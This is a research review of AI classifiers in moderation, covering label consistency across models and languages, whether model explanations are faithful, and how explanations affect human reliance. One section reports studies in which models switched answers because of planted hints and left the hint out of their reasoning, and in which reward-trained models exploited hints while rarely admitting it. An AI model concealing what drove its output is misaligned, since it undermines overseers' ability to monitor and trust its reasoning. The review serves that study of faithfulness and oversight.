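These results don't show that individual labels stayed the same. The statistical test compares how often each version of the prompt is right. If a new layout corrected 50 labels and spoiled 50 others, the test would find no effect, but 100 people would have received a different label. Çelebi and Penczynski also caution that their texts use a narrow vocabulary and that their codebooks are unusually precise. Social media posts have neither advantage, and a definition of grooming may leave more to judgement than a definition of a promise.

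Some changes that should be irrelevant strongly affect small models. The models Hu tested chose A for "flag" or B for "do not flag". Rewording the policy left the direction of a model's errors unchanged in 11 of 12 tests, so a model that mostly raised false alarms continued to do so. Swapping the two letters reversed the direction in four tests, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B.

### Different models

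Newer models can agree closely if they have detailed rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had several models label real ChatGPT conversations, first with a paragraph defining each category and then with a long rulebook covering difficult cases. When labelling harassment with the paragraph, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47 of every 1,000 conversations. With the harassment rulebook, which is over 300 lines long, they disagreed on 1.5 per 1,000.

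Part of that improvement may come from the models flagging less. The rulebook excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards the chatbot, among other things, and two models that leave more conversations unflagged will agree more often. Berlin and Swanda weighted the results to reflect ordinary traffic, where harassment is rare, so a chance-corrected figure would be more informative. Still, the rulebook clearly settled many disputes. Most of the remaining disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand were ambiguous cases in which the models cited different rules from the rulebook. The stated reasons were useful here because they showed the rulebook's writers which passages needed work.

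Without shared rules, commercial systems differ much more. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same templates, then scored them with seven systems from 2024 and 2025. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The same attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service and 0.94 with Mistral's.

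Two systems can give a sentence different scores but the same label, because each system has its own scale. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, so both averages for "woke people" are high enough to be flagged. But some differences are too large to be explained by scale. For sentences that combined praise with a racial slur against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.86 or more, depending on the slur, while OpenAI's service gave 0.14 or less. The systems apparently follow different rules about whether a slur is hateful in itself.

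Labels were also inconsistent within single systems. For the general-purpose models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the score at which a sentence was labelled "hate speech" depended on the group it mentioned. Two sentences with the same score could therefore get different labels if they mentioned different groups.

Agreement between models can also be misleading, because models may make the same mistakes. On the promise task, Çelebi and Penczynski found an alpha of 0.89 to 0.91 between successive GPT models, compared with 0.48 between the two original human annotators. This comparison probably favours the models, since the study used only messages on which the humans had agreed. Even so, the best GPT model differed from the human label on about 12% of those messages.

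### Different languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, using public test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as one quoting an insult to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows three of the systems: an ordinary toxicity classifier and two language models built for moderation. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless sentences flagged, and the second is the share of hateful sentences missed.

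| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| French | 42% / 54% | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Portuguese | 58% / 25% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The toxicity classifier flagged any sentence that scored above 0.5 in every language. But its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same threshold left French speakers less protected from hateful sentences and silenced more Portuguese speakers who had written harmless ones. Separate thresholds would balance these errors better, but would mostly exchange one for the other, because the classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones little better than chance in every language (AUC 0.52 to 0.64).

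The larger models are better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart, but the improvement varies by language. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard model and the 8B version, the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. An average across all the languages would hide how little Arabic and Hindi improved. Reporting only false alarms would be even more misleading, because Hindi would look like the language in which Qwen3Guard performs best.

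The sentences are not translations of one another, so some of the differences may come from how people wrote them. Chance also produces gaps. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, tests of 100 sentences per language would still show an average gap of 9 points between the best and the worst. The gaps in missed hate speech were larger than chance would explain for all three systems in the table. But the two moderation models are designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and all three authors are connected with a company that builds competing technology. Neither fact explains why results are so much worse for Arabic and Hindi than for the other languages.

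### Is inconsistency unfair in itself?

Two moderation models could each wrongly remove 10% of acceptable posts, one always making its mistakes on the same kinds of posts and the other making them at random. Their accuracy is the same, so if the second model is worse, it must be for some other reason.

Fasching and Lelkes argue that inconsistent decisions look arbitrary, erode trust and protect some groups less than others. Their main evidence compares different companies' systems, but the argument is stronger within one platform, because two platforms may reasonably have different rules. If a platform removes one user's post and leaves up an identical one, nothing in the posts justifies the difference, and the platform could not honestly explain it in a statement of reasons. Random errors also make the rules harder to learn and easier to evade. If a filter catches a grooming message 80%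 of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who sends it three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one copy through.

One objection is that a platform could treat the two users alike by removing both posts, which would harm a second person without helping the first. Equal treatment seems to have little value when it comes from repeating a mistake. Another objection is that random errors are shared among all users. With the random model, everyone loses about one acceptable post in ten. The consistent model may remove none of most people's acceptable posts but nearly all of those by speakers of one dialect, which seems less fair.

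It is also not obvious which cases are alike. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old to keep a chat secret from their mother, which is a warning sign if it comes from an unknown adult but not if it comes from an older sister planning a surprise present. A model that sees only the text will give both messages the same label and be wrong about one of them. Fair treatment requires the label to change with relevant details, such as the sender, but not with irrelevant ones, such as the language.

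The case for treating inconsistency as a separate harm seems strongest when the label leads to a penalty, such as removing a post or suspending an employee, because the person penalised is owed a justification that also applies to everyone else. The case is weaker when the label leads to help. If two people send a crisis line the same message and only one gets a call back, the other has been badly let down, but mainly because nobody called them, and calling neither would be worse.

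## Do a model's stated reasons show how it reached the label?

A justification is of little use if the stated reasons had no influence on the label. Reading the reasons is not enough to tell whether they did, so researchers change the model's input, check whether the label changes, and compare the result with the reasons the model gave.

### Inserting a word

Suppose a user posts, "My neighbours played music until four again and I can't stand them." A model labels the post acceptable. When a tester inserts "foreign" before "neighbours", the label changes to hate speech. The new explanation is that the post expresses strong hostility towards the neighbours. But the first version expressed the same hostility, so the inserted word must have changed the label. The tester counts the explanation as unfaithful because it omits that word.

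Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced this *counterfactual test* in 2023. A model's score is the share of label-changing words that its explanations mention:

score = P(the explanation mentions the word | the word changed the label)

An explanation can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole post, since it then mentions every inserted word without showing which ones mattered. The Correlational Counterfactual Test, a 2024 version, fixes this by also counting insertions that made little difference. It measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions an inserted word and how much that word shifts the probabilities of the labels. If inserting "foreign" raises the probability of hate speech from 0.20 to 0.45, the shift is 0.25, even though the label stays the same.

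Many commercial models don't reveal those probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, therefore propose a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which records only whether the label changed. Let a and b be the numbers of label-changing words that the explanations mention and leave out, and let c and d be the same numbers for words that changed nothing. Then

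phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The table shows the results of the original test and the phi-CCT for four invented models. For each model, a tester makes 1,000 insertions, 100 of which change the label.

| Model's habit | Mentions, label changed (of 100) | Mentions, label unchanged (of 900) | Original score | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the whole post | 100 | 900 | 100% | Cannot be calculated |
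| Mentions words at random | 60 | 540 | 60% | 0 |
| Somewhat selective | 60 | 270 | 60% | 0.19 |
| Very selective | 60 | 45 | 60% | 0.54 |

The original test gives the last three models the same score, although only two of them reveal anything about which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues ran the tests on 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, using three sets of commonsense questions. Phi predicted 92% of the variation in the 2024 score, compared with 6% for the original test. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. This fits an older result from ArticulateRules, a 2024 set of tests in which models sorted texts by a simple rule and then had to state the rule. GPT-3 could not state 7 of 10 rules even after extra training on correct explanations, but GPT-4 did much better.

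The word-insertion tests can misjudge explanations in ways that matter for moderation. If a post already contains a slur, adding a second one won't change the label, so an explanation that cites the new slur scores lower even if the model relied on both. The software also checks only for the inserted word itself, so it would count an explanation as mentioning "foreign" if it said the word played no part in the decision, but not if it referred to the neighbours' nationality instead.

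Siegel and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about their own good results. If there is one natural way to answer a question, a competent model will probably use it, and a model trained to sound like a person will probably describe it. The explanation will then match the model's actual reasoning only by coincidence. Such a match is least likely when a model relies on something no moderator would accept as a reason, such as the name of a forum, and people most need explanations to reveal that kind of reliance.

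### Hints that change the answer

Another test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

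In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with more explicit hints and 12 freely available models, including Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its earlier figure, but Young attributes the difference partly to the clearer hints and to looser criteria for what counts as acknowledging one. The increase therefore doesn't show that models became much more faithful in a year. Scores also depend on the judge. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to read the reasoning, and a second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A faithfulness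 percentage therefore means little unless the same judge has scored all the models being compared.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so in 79.4% of cases when it was about a leaked answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Moderation systems often supply similar context, such as a note that an account has broken the rules before. If models treat such notes the same way, a note could determine the label without the model mentioning it in its reasons.

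These hints all pointed to wrong answers, so the rates may be better than they would be in ordinary use. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The shortcuts a classifier learns in training are usually helpful during training, because they raise its score. In the Anthropic paper, models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

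Moderators and users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to contain reasons. Either way, a platform that shows users a brief summary should test the summary separately.

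More accurate models tended to be more faithful. Across the 12 models, Young's figures give a correlation of about 0.69 between accuracy on the questions without hints and the rate of acknowledging hints. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranked first on both, but OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranked eighth for accuracy and third for faithfulness, so choosing a model for its accuracy does not ensure that its reasons are faithful.

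### Stated influence and measured influence

Some classifiers, such as insider-threat software, work from a table of facts about a person rather than free text, so testers can measure how much each fact influences the output. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this for loan applications in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using a model that estimated the chance that a borrower would repay. They used a method called SHAP, which replaces some of a borrower's details with typical values, records how the estimate changes, and averages the effect of each detail over many combinations. This took about 440 runs of the model for each of 250 loans.

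They also asked three small models whether each detail, such as income, would count for or against an application, and compared the answers with the measured effects. In all three models' answers, a high ratio of debt to income counted against the borrower. The measured effects matched this for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but for Gemma-2-9B, high ratios seemed to raise the estimated chance of repayment.

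A lender relying on Gemma's explanation would have had the direction of the effect wrong, which is a serious error. But AlMarri and colleagues report this comparison for only two details of the loan, and the stated and measured directions matched in five of the six combinations of model and detail. Their warning in the abstract that self-explanations "often fail to align" with the measurements seems stronger than this evidence supports. They also asked about debt in general, not about a particular loan, so Gemma may have repeated common financial wisdom instead of describing its own behaviour.

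### Predicting the next label

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. In their example, a model assesses a patient for heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

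(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. One task, predicting which employees would soon leave a company, is fairly close to workplace monitoring. Explanations from every model helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped much less on moral dilemmas (6%) than on diabetes (43%), and it is unclear which of these hate speech would resemble more. Some of the remaining errors occur because nobody can fully predict a model that changes its answers between runs. That alone would limit Qwen3-32B's score to 78%, but it scored 36%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

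Explanations were also sometimes badly misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model (7.7% for GPT-5.2), all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A moderation model could similarly cite a neutral rule for removing an attack on one group, then leave up the same attack on another.

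Researchers disagree about whether the helpful explanations draw on any self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt it, because a model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its labels and has no separate record of how it reached them. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Readers of such an explanation apparently learn mostly what any capable model would say to defend the same answer.

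Mayne and colleagues argue that tests based on hints stop working as models stop following the hints. The models in Young's experiment still followed between 20% and 45% of them on average. But the results for both tests come from models that companies have since replaced. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which cites safety documents for newer systems including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness results. Anyone buying a classifier built on a current model will probably have to test its explanations themselves.

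### Sounding like an examiner

Deception detection is a hard case because the labels are unreliable and there are many ways to justify them. Forensic psychologists have long lists of signs that might distinguish lies from true statements, such as missing detail, hesitation and evasive answers. Language models are trained on text that describes these signs, so they can write a fluent justification for either label.

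Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 classifiers that judged written or transcribed statements. Average accuracy, adjusted to an equal number of lies and true statements, was 74.4%. Methods in which trained people code statements by hand reach about 70%, so the reviewers suggest a ceiling of 70% to 75% for current research methods. Prompted language models were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical classifiers, while fine-tuned models like BERT were 3.5 points more accurate.

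The reviewers searched the literature in March 2025, so the result does not cover the strongest models of 2026. But better models would not fix the flaws in the data. Only about 12% of the research reports used fully verifiable statements. In one popular dataset, the true hotel reviews came from a travel site and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier can succeed by telling the two sources apart. Loconte and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 4.7 points when researchers tested classifiers on a different dataset.

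An accuracy of 74.4% is much better than the roughly 54% that people manage unaided, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies and a classifier is right about 74.4% of each kind. It will flag about 74 lies and 230 true statements, so about three in four accusations will be false. A language model can give a well-written reason for each accusation, including the false ones.

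Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, looked at what such reasons contain. They gave three models courtroom testimony, descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked, and hotel reviews. Each set had equal or nearly equal numbers of true and deceptive items, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows how often Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gave the right label when its explanation cited each sign, with the number of explanations in brackets.

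| Sign cited | Testimony | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific detail, or a lack of it | 86% (29) | 58% (52) | 65% (1,091) |
| Vagueness | 79% (14) | 31% (16) | 63% (117) |
| Hesitation and filler words | 84% (25) | 61% (28) | Not applicable |
| Justification | 43% (23) | 69% (13) | 42% (27) |

Vagueness seemed to be a useful sign of deception in court but a misleading one in everyday talk. Llama labelled all 16 of the descriptions it called vague "deceptive", but 11 of them were true. One speaker complained about a former friend and referred to "that whole reason" without saying what the reason was. People often talk like this when they are upset, but the model treated it as a sign of lying.

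Most of the other figures come from too few cases to support firm conclusions. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, cited filler words only four times. When it cited specific detail, it was right in 73% of cases for testimony, 62% for descriptions and 59% for hotel reviews. Even the testimony figures should be read with caution, because the dataset treats a guilty verdict as proof that the defendant lied.

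The table shows only how often the label was right when the explanation mentioned a given sign, not whether that sign produced the label. To test whether hesitation mattered, a tester could delete every "um" from the transcript and run the model again. If the label stayed "deceptive", the rest of the transcript was enough to produce it, though the hesitation may also have influenced the original result.

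The explanations sound competent because they cite signs that, as Miah and colleagues point out, match established theories. One theory holds that true memories contain more sensory detail, and another that lying takes mental effort and so causes pauses. A forensic examiner might write, "The account is vague at the crucial point, the speaker hesitates, and the justification comes before anyone has asked for it." A model can write the same sentence about a true statement. Expert alignment would be high because specialists use these criteria, but the label would be wrong.

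### How much credit an explanation deserves

The explanation "Deceptive, because the witness hesitates" means that hesitation led the model to its label. It also suggests that the witness hesitated because they were lying. A faithfulness test could confirm that hesitation led to the label even if the witness was telling the truth and was merely nervous.

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes that a model should get credit for as much as the evidence supports, and no more. Predicting what people choose, writing a plausible rationale for a choice, and explaining why someone made it are different achievements. Correct predictions on new cases are evidence that a model can predict choices, and experts' approval of a rationale is evidence that it can write plausible ones, but neither shows that the model has identified what caused the choice.

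To claim an explanation, researchers would have to meet four conditions. Applied to the hesitant witness, they might look like this:

1. Name the cause. "Lying takes mental effort, which produces pauses" is specific enough to test, while "the witness seems evasive" is not.
2. Rule out systems that only sound right. A model that sees the label first and then adds textbook phrases about hesitation should do worse on whatever test the researchers use.
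3. Choose evidence that fits the cause. Researchers could give some liars time to rehearse, which should reduce the effort and therefore the pauses, and see whether the model's account changes accordingly.
4. Limit the claim to the setting. Success with courtroom testimony would not extend to text messages, where nobody can hear a pause.

Wang gives the example of a model that predicts how people gamble and attributes their choices to a fear of losses. A general dislike of risk could produce many of the same choices. To tell which is responsible, researchers would need to use gambles for which the two explanations predict different choices, or change what people regard as a loss.

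One objection is that people are no better at explaining their own decisions. In some experiments, researchers secretly swapped the option a participant had chosen, and participants gave convincing reasons for a choice they had never made. Wang replies that psychologists already treat people's accounts of their own behaviour as data that needs checking, which is a reason to check models' explanations too. Another objection is that an explanation only has to help its reader understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts that use, as long as nobody presents the explanation as a scientific finding about the person being classified.

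The proposal seems right about deception and suicide risk, where a label implies something about a person's mind. It is less relevant to a post that breaks a rule against slurs, since the moderator need not know why the user wrote it. Its main weakness is that Wang sets no thresholds and lets researchers choose which rival systems to rule out. A company could choose one that is easy to rule out and claim to have met the standard.

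### Reasons that a reader can check

An explanation that doesn't show how the model reached its label may still be useful if it points to evidence. If a model flags a chat as grooming and quotes an adult asking a child to delete their messages, a moderator can look for that request in the chat and act on it.

Readers can check some kinds of reasons more fully than others. They can count nine "um"s in a witness's transcript, but they cannot confirm from it that the pauses were signs of lying. Checking a claim that the model ignored the speaker's accent requires tests of the model like those above. A model might also accurately quote two sentences about wanting to die but leave out a third that identifies them as song lyrics, so readers need to see the whole message.

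Reasons for *not* flagging someone are harder to use, because they usually point to something missing, as in "not at risk, because the writer mentions no plan". *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) studied reasons of this form in small open models. The models chose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and described what was missing from one they had rejected. When they named a specific missing fact, the profile contained it about 32% of the time. A reader could catch such an error only by reading the profile, and a service that screens thousands of messages will not read most of those it leaves unflagged.

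When a fact really was missing, Rastogi also added it to see whether the model's choice changed. In one example, Llama 3.1 rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model chose that film after Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but not after an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Across the first group of models, adding the missing fact changed choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, but this effect did not clearly reappear with a second group of models or with more profiles to choose from. The same irrelevant sentence also changed choices more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to one the model had not mentioned, so some choices depended on where the text was added, regardless of its content.

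A crisis service could run the same check on its own classifier. It would take messages that the model had labelled "not at risk" with the lack of a plan as the stated reason, add a sentence describing a plan to each, and count how many labels changed. If many stayed the same, the lack of a plan was not the real reason, and the model would probably miss people who do have a plan.

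## Do explanations help people catch the model's mistakes?

A crisis service can check its classifier by editing messages and running the model again, but a counsellor with a flagged message has no time for that. The counsellor decides whether to act based on the message, the label and the stated reasons. Researchers call following a wrong label *overreliance*. Reasons can reduce overreliance only if they tend to be less convincing when the label is wrong, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system illustrated.

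Explanations that are equally convincing for right and wrong labels can still improve decisions. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 posts correctly, and its explanations make a moderator 10 percentage points more likely to accept any label. The moderator will accept 8 more correct labels and 2 more wrong ones, so decisions improve overall even though the moderator catches fewer mistakes. Telling the moderator that the model is usually right might have had the same effect.

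The result is different for someone who reviews only flags for a rare behaviour. In the earlier screening example, 180 of the 670 flags were correct. A reviewer whose acceptance rate rose by 10 percentage points for both correct and incorrect flags would accept 18 more true cases and 49 more false alarms. Most experiments use models that are right on most of the cases people see, so their results can overstate how useful explanations would be to this reviewer.

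### Explanations that fit any prediction

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and reliance in an experiment with 320 online participants. Half judged whether American adults earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half whether secondary school students would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 people, using a table of facts about each one and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The predictions were right about 72% to 76% of the time for income and 67% to 69% for students.

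A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or one that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to use propaganda and logical fallacies.

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. But participants followed the model's prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was smaller and borderline significant for persuasive explanations, and the propaganda seems to have put some readers off. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often participants followed the model.

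In a follow-up analysis, explanations increased reliance on the model's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which predictions to reject. The model was right about 70% of the time, so following it should usually help. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the model, as were 31% of those who read neutral explanations, but only 23% of those who read persuasive explanations or propaganda. That difference could be due to chance, and the team had not planned the comparison of right and wrong predictions in advance, so the result needs repeating.

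A model that can explain away contrary evidence will often sound convincing when it is wrong. In one profile, a 28-year-old executive worked 28 hours a week, and GPT-4o predicted a high income. Short hours count against that prediction, but the neutral explanation suggested that bonuses and stock options could make up for them, the persuasive one presented them as a possible sign of a high hourly wage, and the propaganda described them as "a strategic choice".

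The participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, which should have helped them learn when to distrust the model. Moderators rarely get feedback that quickly. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar patterns of tone and persuasion. They therefore expect similar results with newer models, but they have not tested the explanations from these two models on readers.

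### Length and stated confidence

Features of an explanation that have little to do with its content can also affect how much people trust a label. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate, from a model's explanation, the chance that its answer was right. The answers to exam and trivia questions came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

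People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of answers to the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers distinguished them much better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that readers could not get from the explanations.

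The team then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones typically had 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted short explanations more than the bare phrase, and long ones more still. But longer explanations did not make them better at spotting wrong answers, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase. A moderation service that pads its explanations may therefore make its staff more confident without making them more accurate.

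People also trusted an answer more when its explanation began with more confident wording, from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". To simulate a model that expresses its confidence accurately, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's actual probability. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

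However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that a label is doubtful helps only if someone can act on it, such as by passing the post to a specialist. The labels marked as doubtful must also be wrong more often than the others. The tests by Chegini and colleagues showed that a model that reasons before choosing a label can be about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

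### An explanation of the wrong case

If text raises confidence just by being there, an irrelevant explanation should raise it too. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with a placebo explanation. Their evidence is indirect because the readers were language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) standing in for people, and the subject was household electricity use. A simple statistical model forecast one household's weekly consumption, and the language models explained the forecasts. The language models then made 2,730 judgements across five tasks, with and without explanations.

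| Task | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of a forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out modest gains. In the placebo experiment, some readers got an explanation of a different week's forecast. They were right 45.8% of the time, and their confidence averaged 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for readers given the real explanation and 3.81 for those given none. The placebo's effect on confidence was borderline significant. In the first task, adding an explanation to the full set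 of data did not significantly raise confidence, so the evidence that text alone makes readers more confident is fairly weak.

The fifth result is stronger and more worrying. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the household's records, making past consumption look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The resulting forecasts were unreliable, and readers noticed this 30% of the time without explanations but only 15% of the time with them. The explanations described how the corrupted figures had led to the forecast, as if those figures were normal.

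An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still mislead if the model's information is wrong. For example, a faulty clock could make ordinary logins look like night-time ones to insider-threat software. The explanation "Flagged for repeated access at 3 a.m." would then give the real reason for the label, and an analyst who saw only that explanation and the software's own data would have little cause to doubt it.

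### Readers who know the subject

People with relevant expertise might be harder to mislead. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 members of the public with 153 primary care physicians in two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs.

The members of the public each saw 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. All participants also saw an image classifier's prediction, which was right for 10 of the 12, and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The table shows how much this help changed their accuracy.

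| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. They rank first in the last column because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the same effects held for a classifier that was right only half the time, written explanations would rank last, and all four kinds of help would lower accuracy. The overall differences between the formats were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did.

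GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often it applied a real medical criterion to an ambiguous feature. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Uneven shape is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat uneven, so a layperson had no obvious reason to object. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that a doctor may have to talk a patient out of a wrong answer before treating the real problem.

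The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition themselves. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly lowered their accuracy, but it had little room to fall, so this is weak evidence for the resilience that Xu and colleagues infer. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, because the students deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did.

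Even physicians were no more accurate when the model's prediction came with a written explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanation and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, although chance could explain the difference. Written explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own answers, since the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 with no AI. That could be useful in a service where uncertain staff can ask a colleague.

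Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Among physicians who read written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were never right when the AI was wrong. This measure is rough because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, and final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The result is a reason to try asking moderators for their own view first, but not strong evidence that doing so works.

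### Better decisions without catching more mistakes

The best result for explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

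Radiologists who got the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

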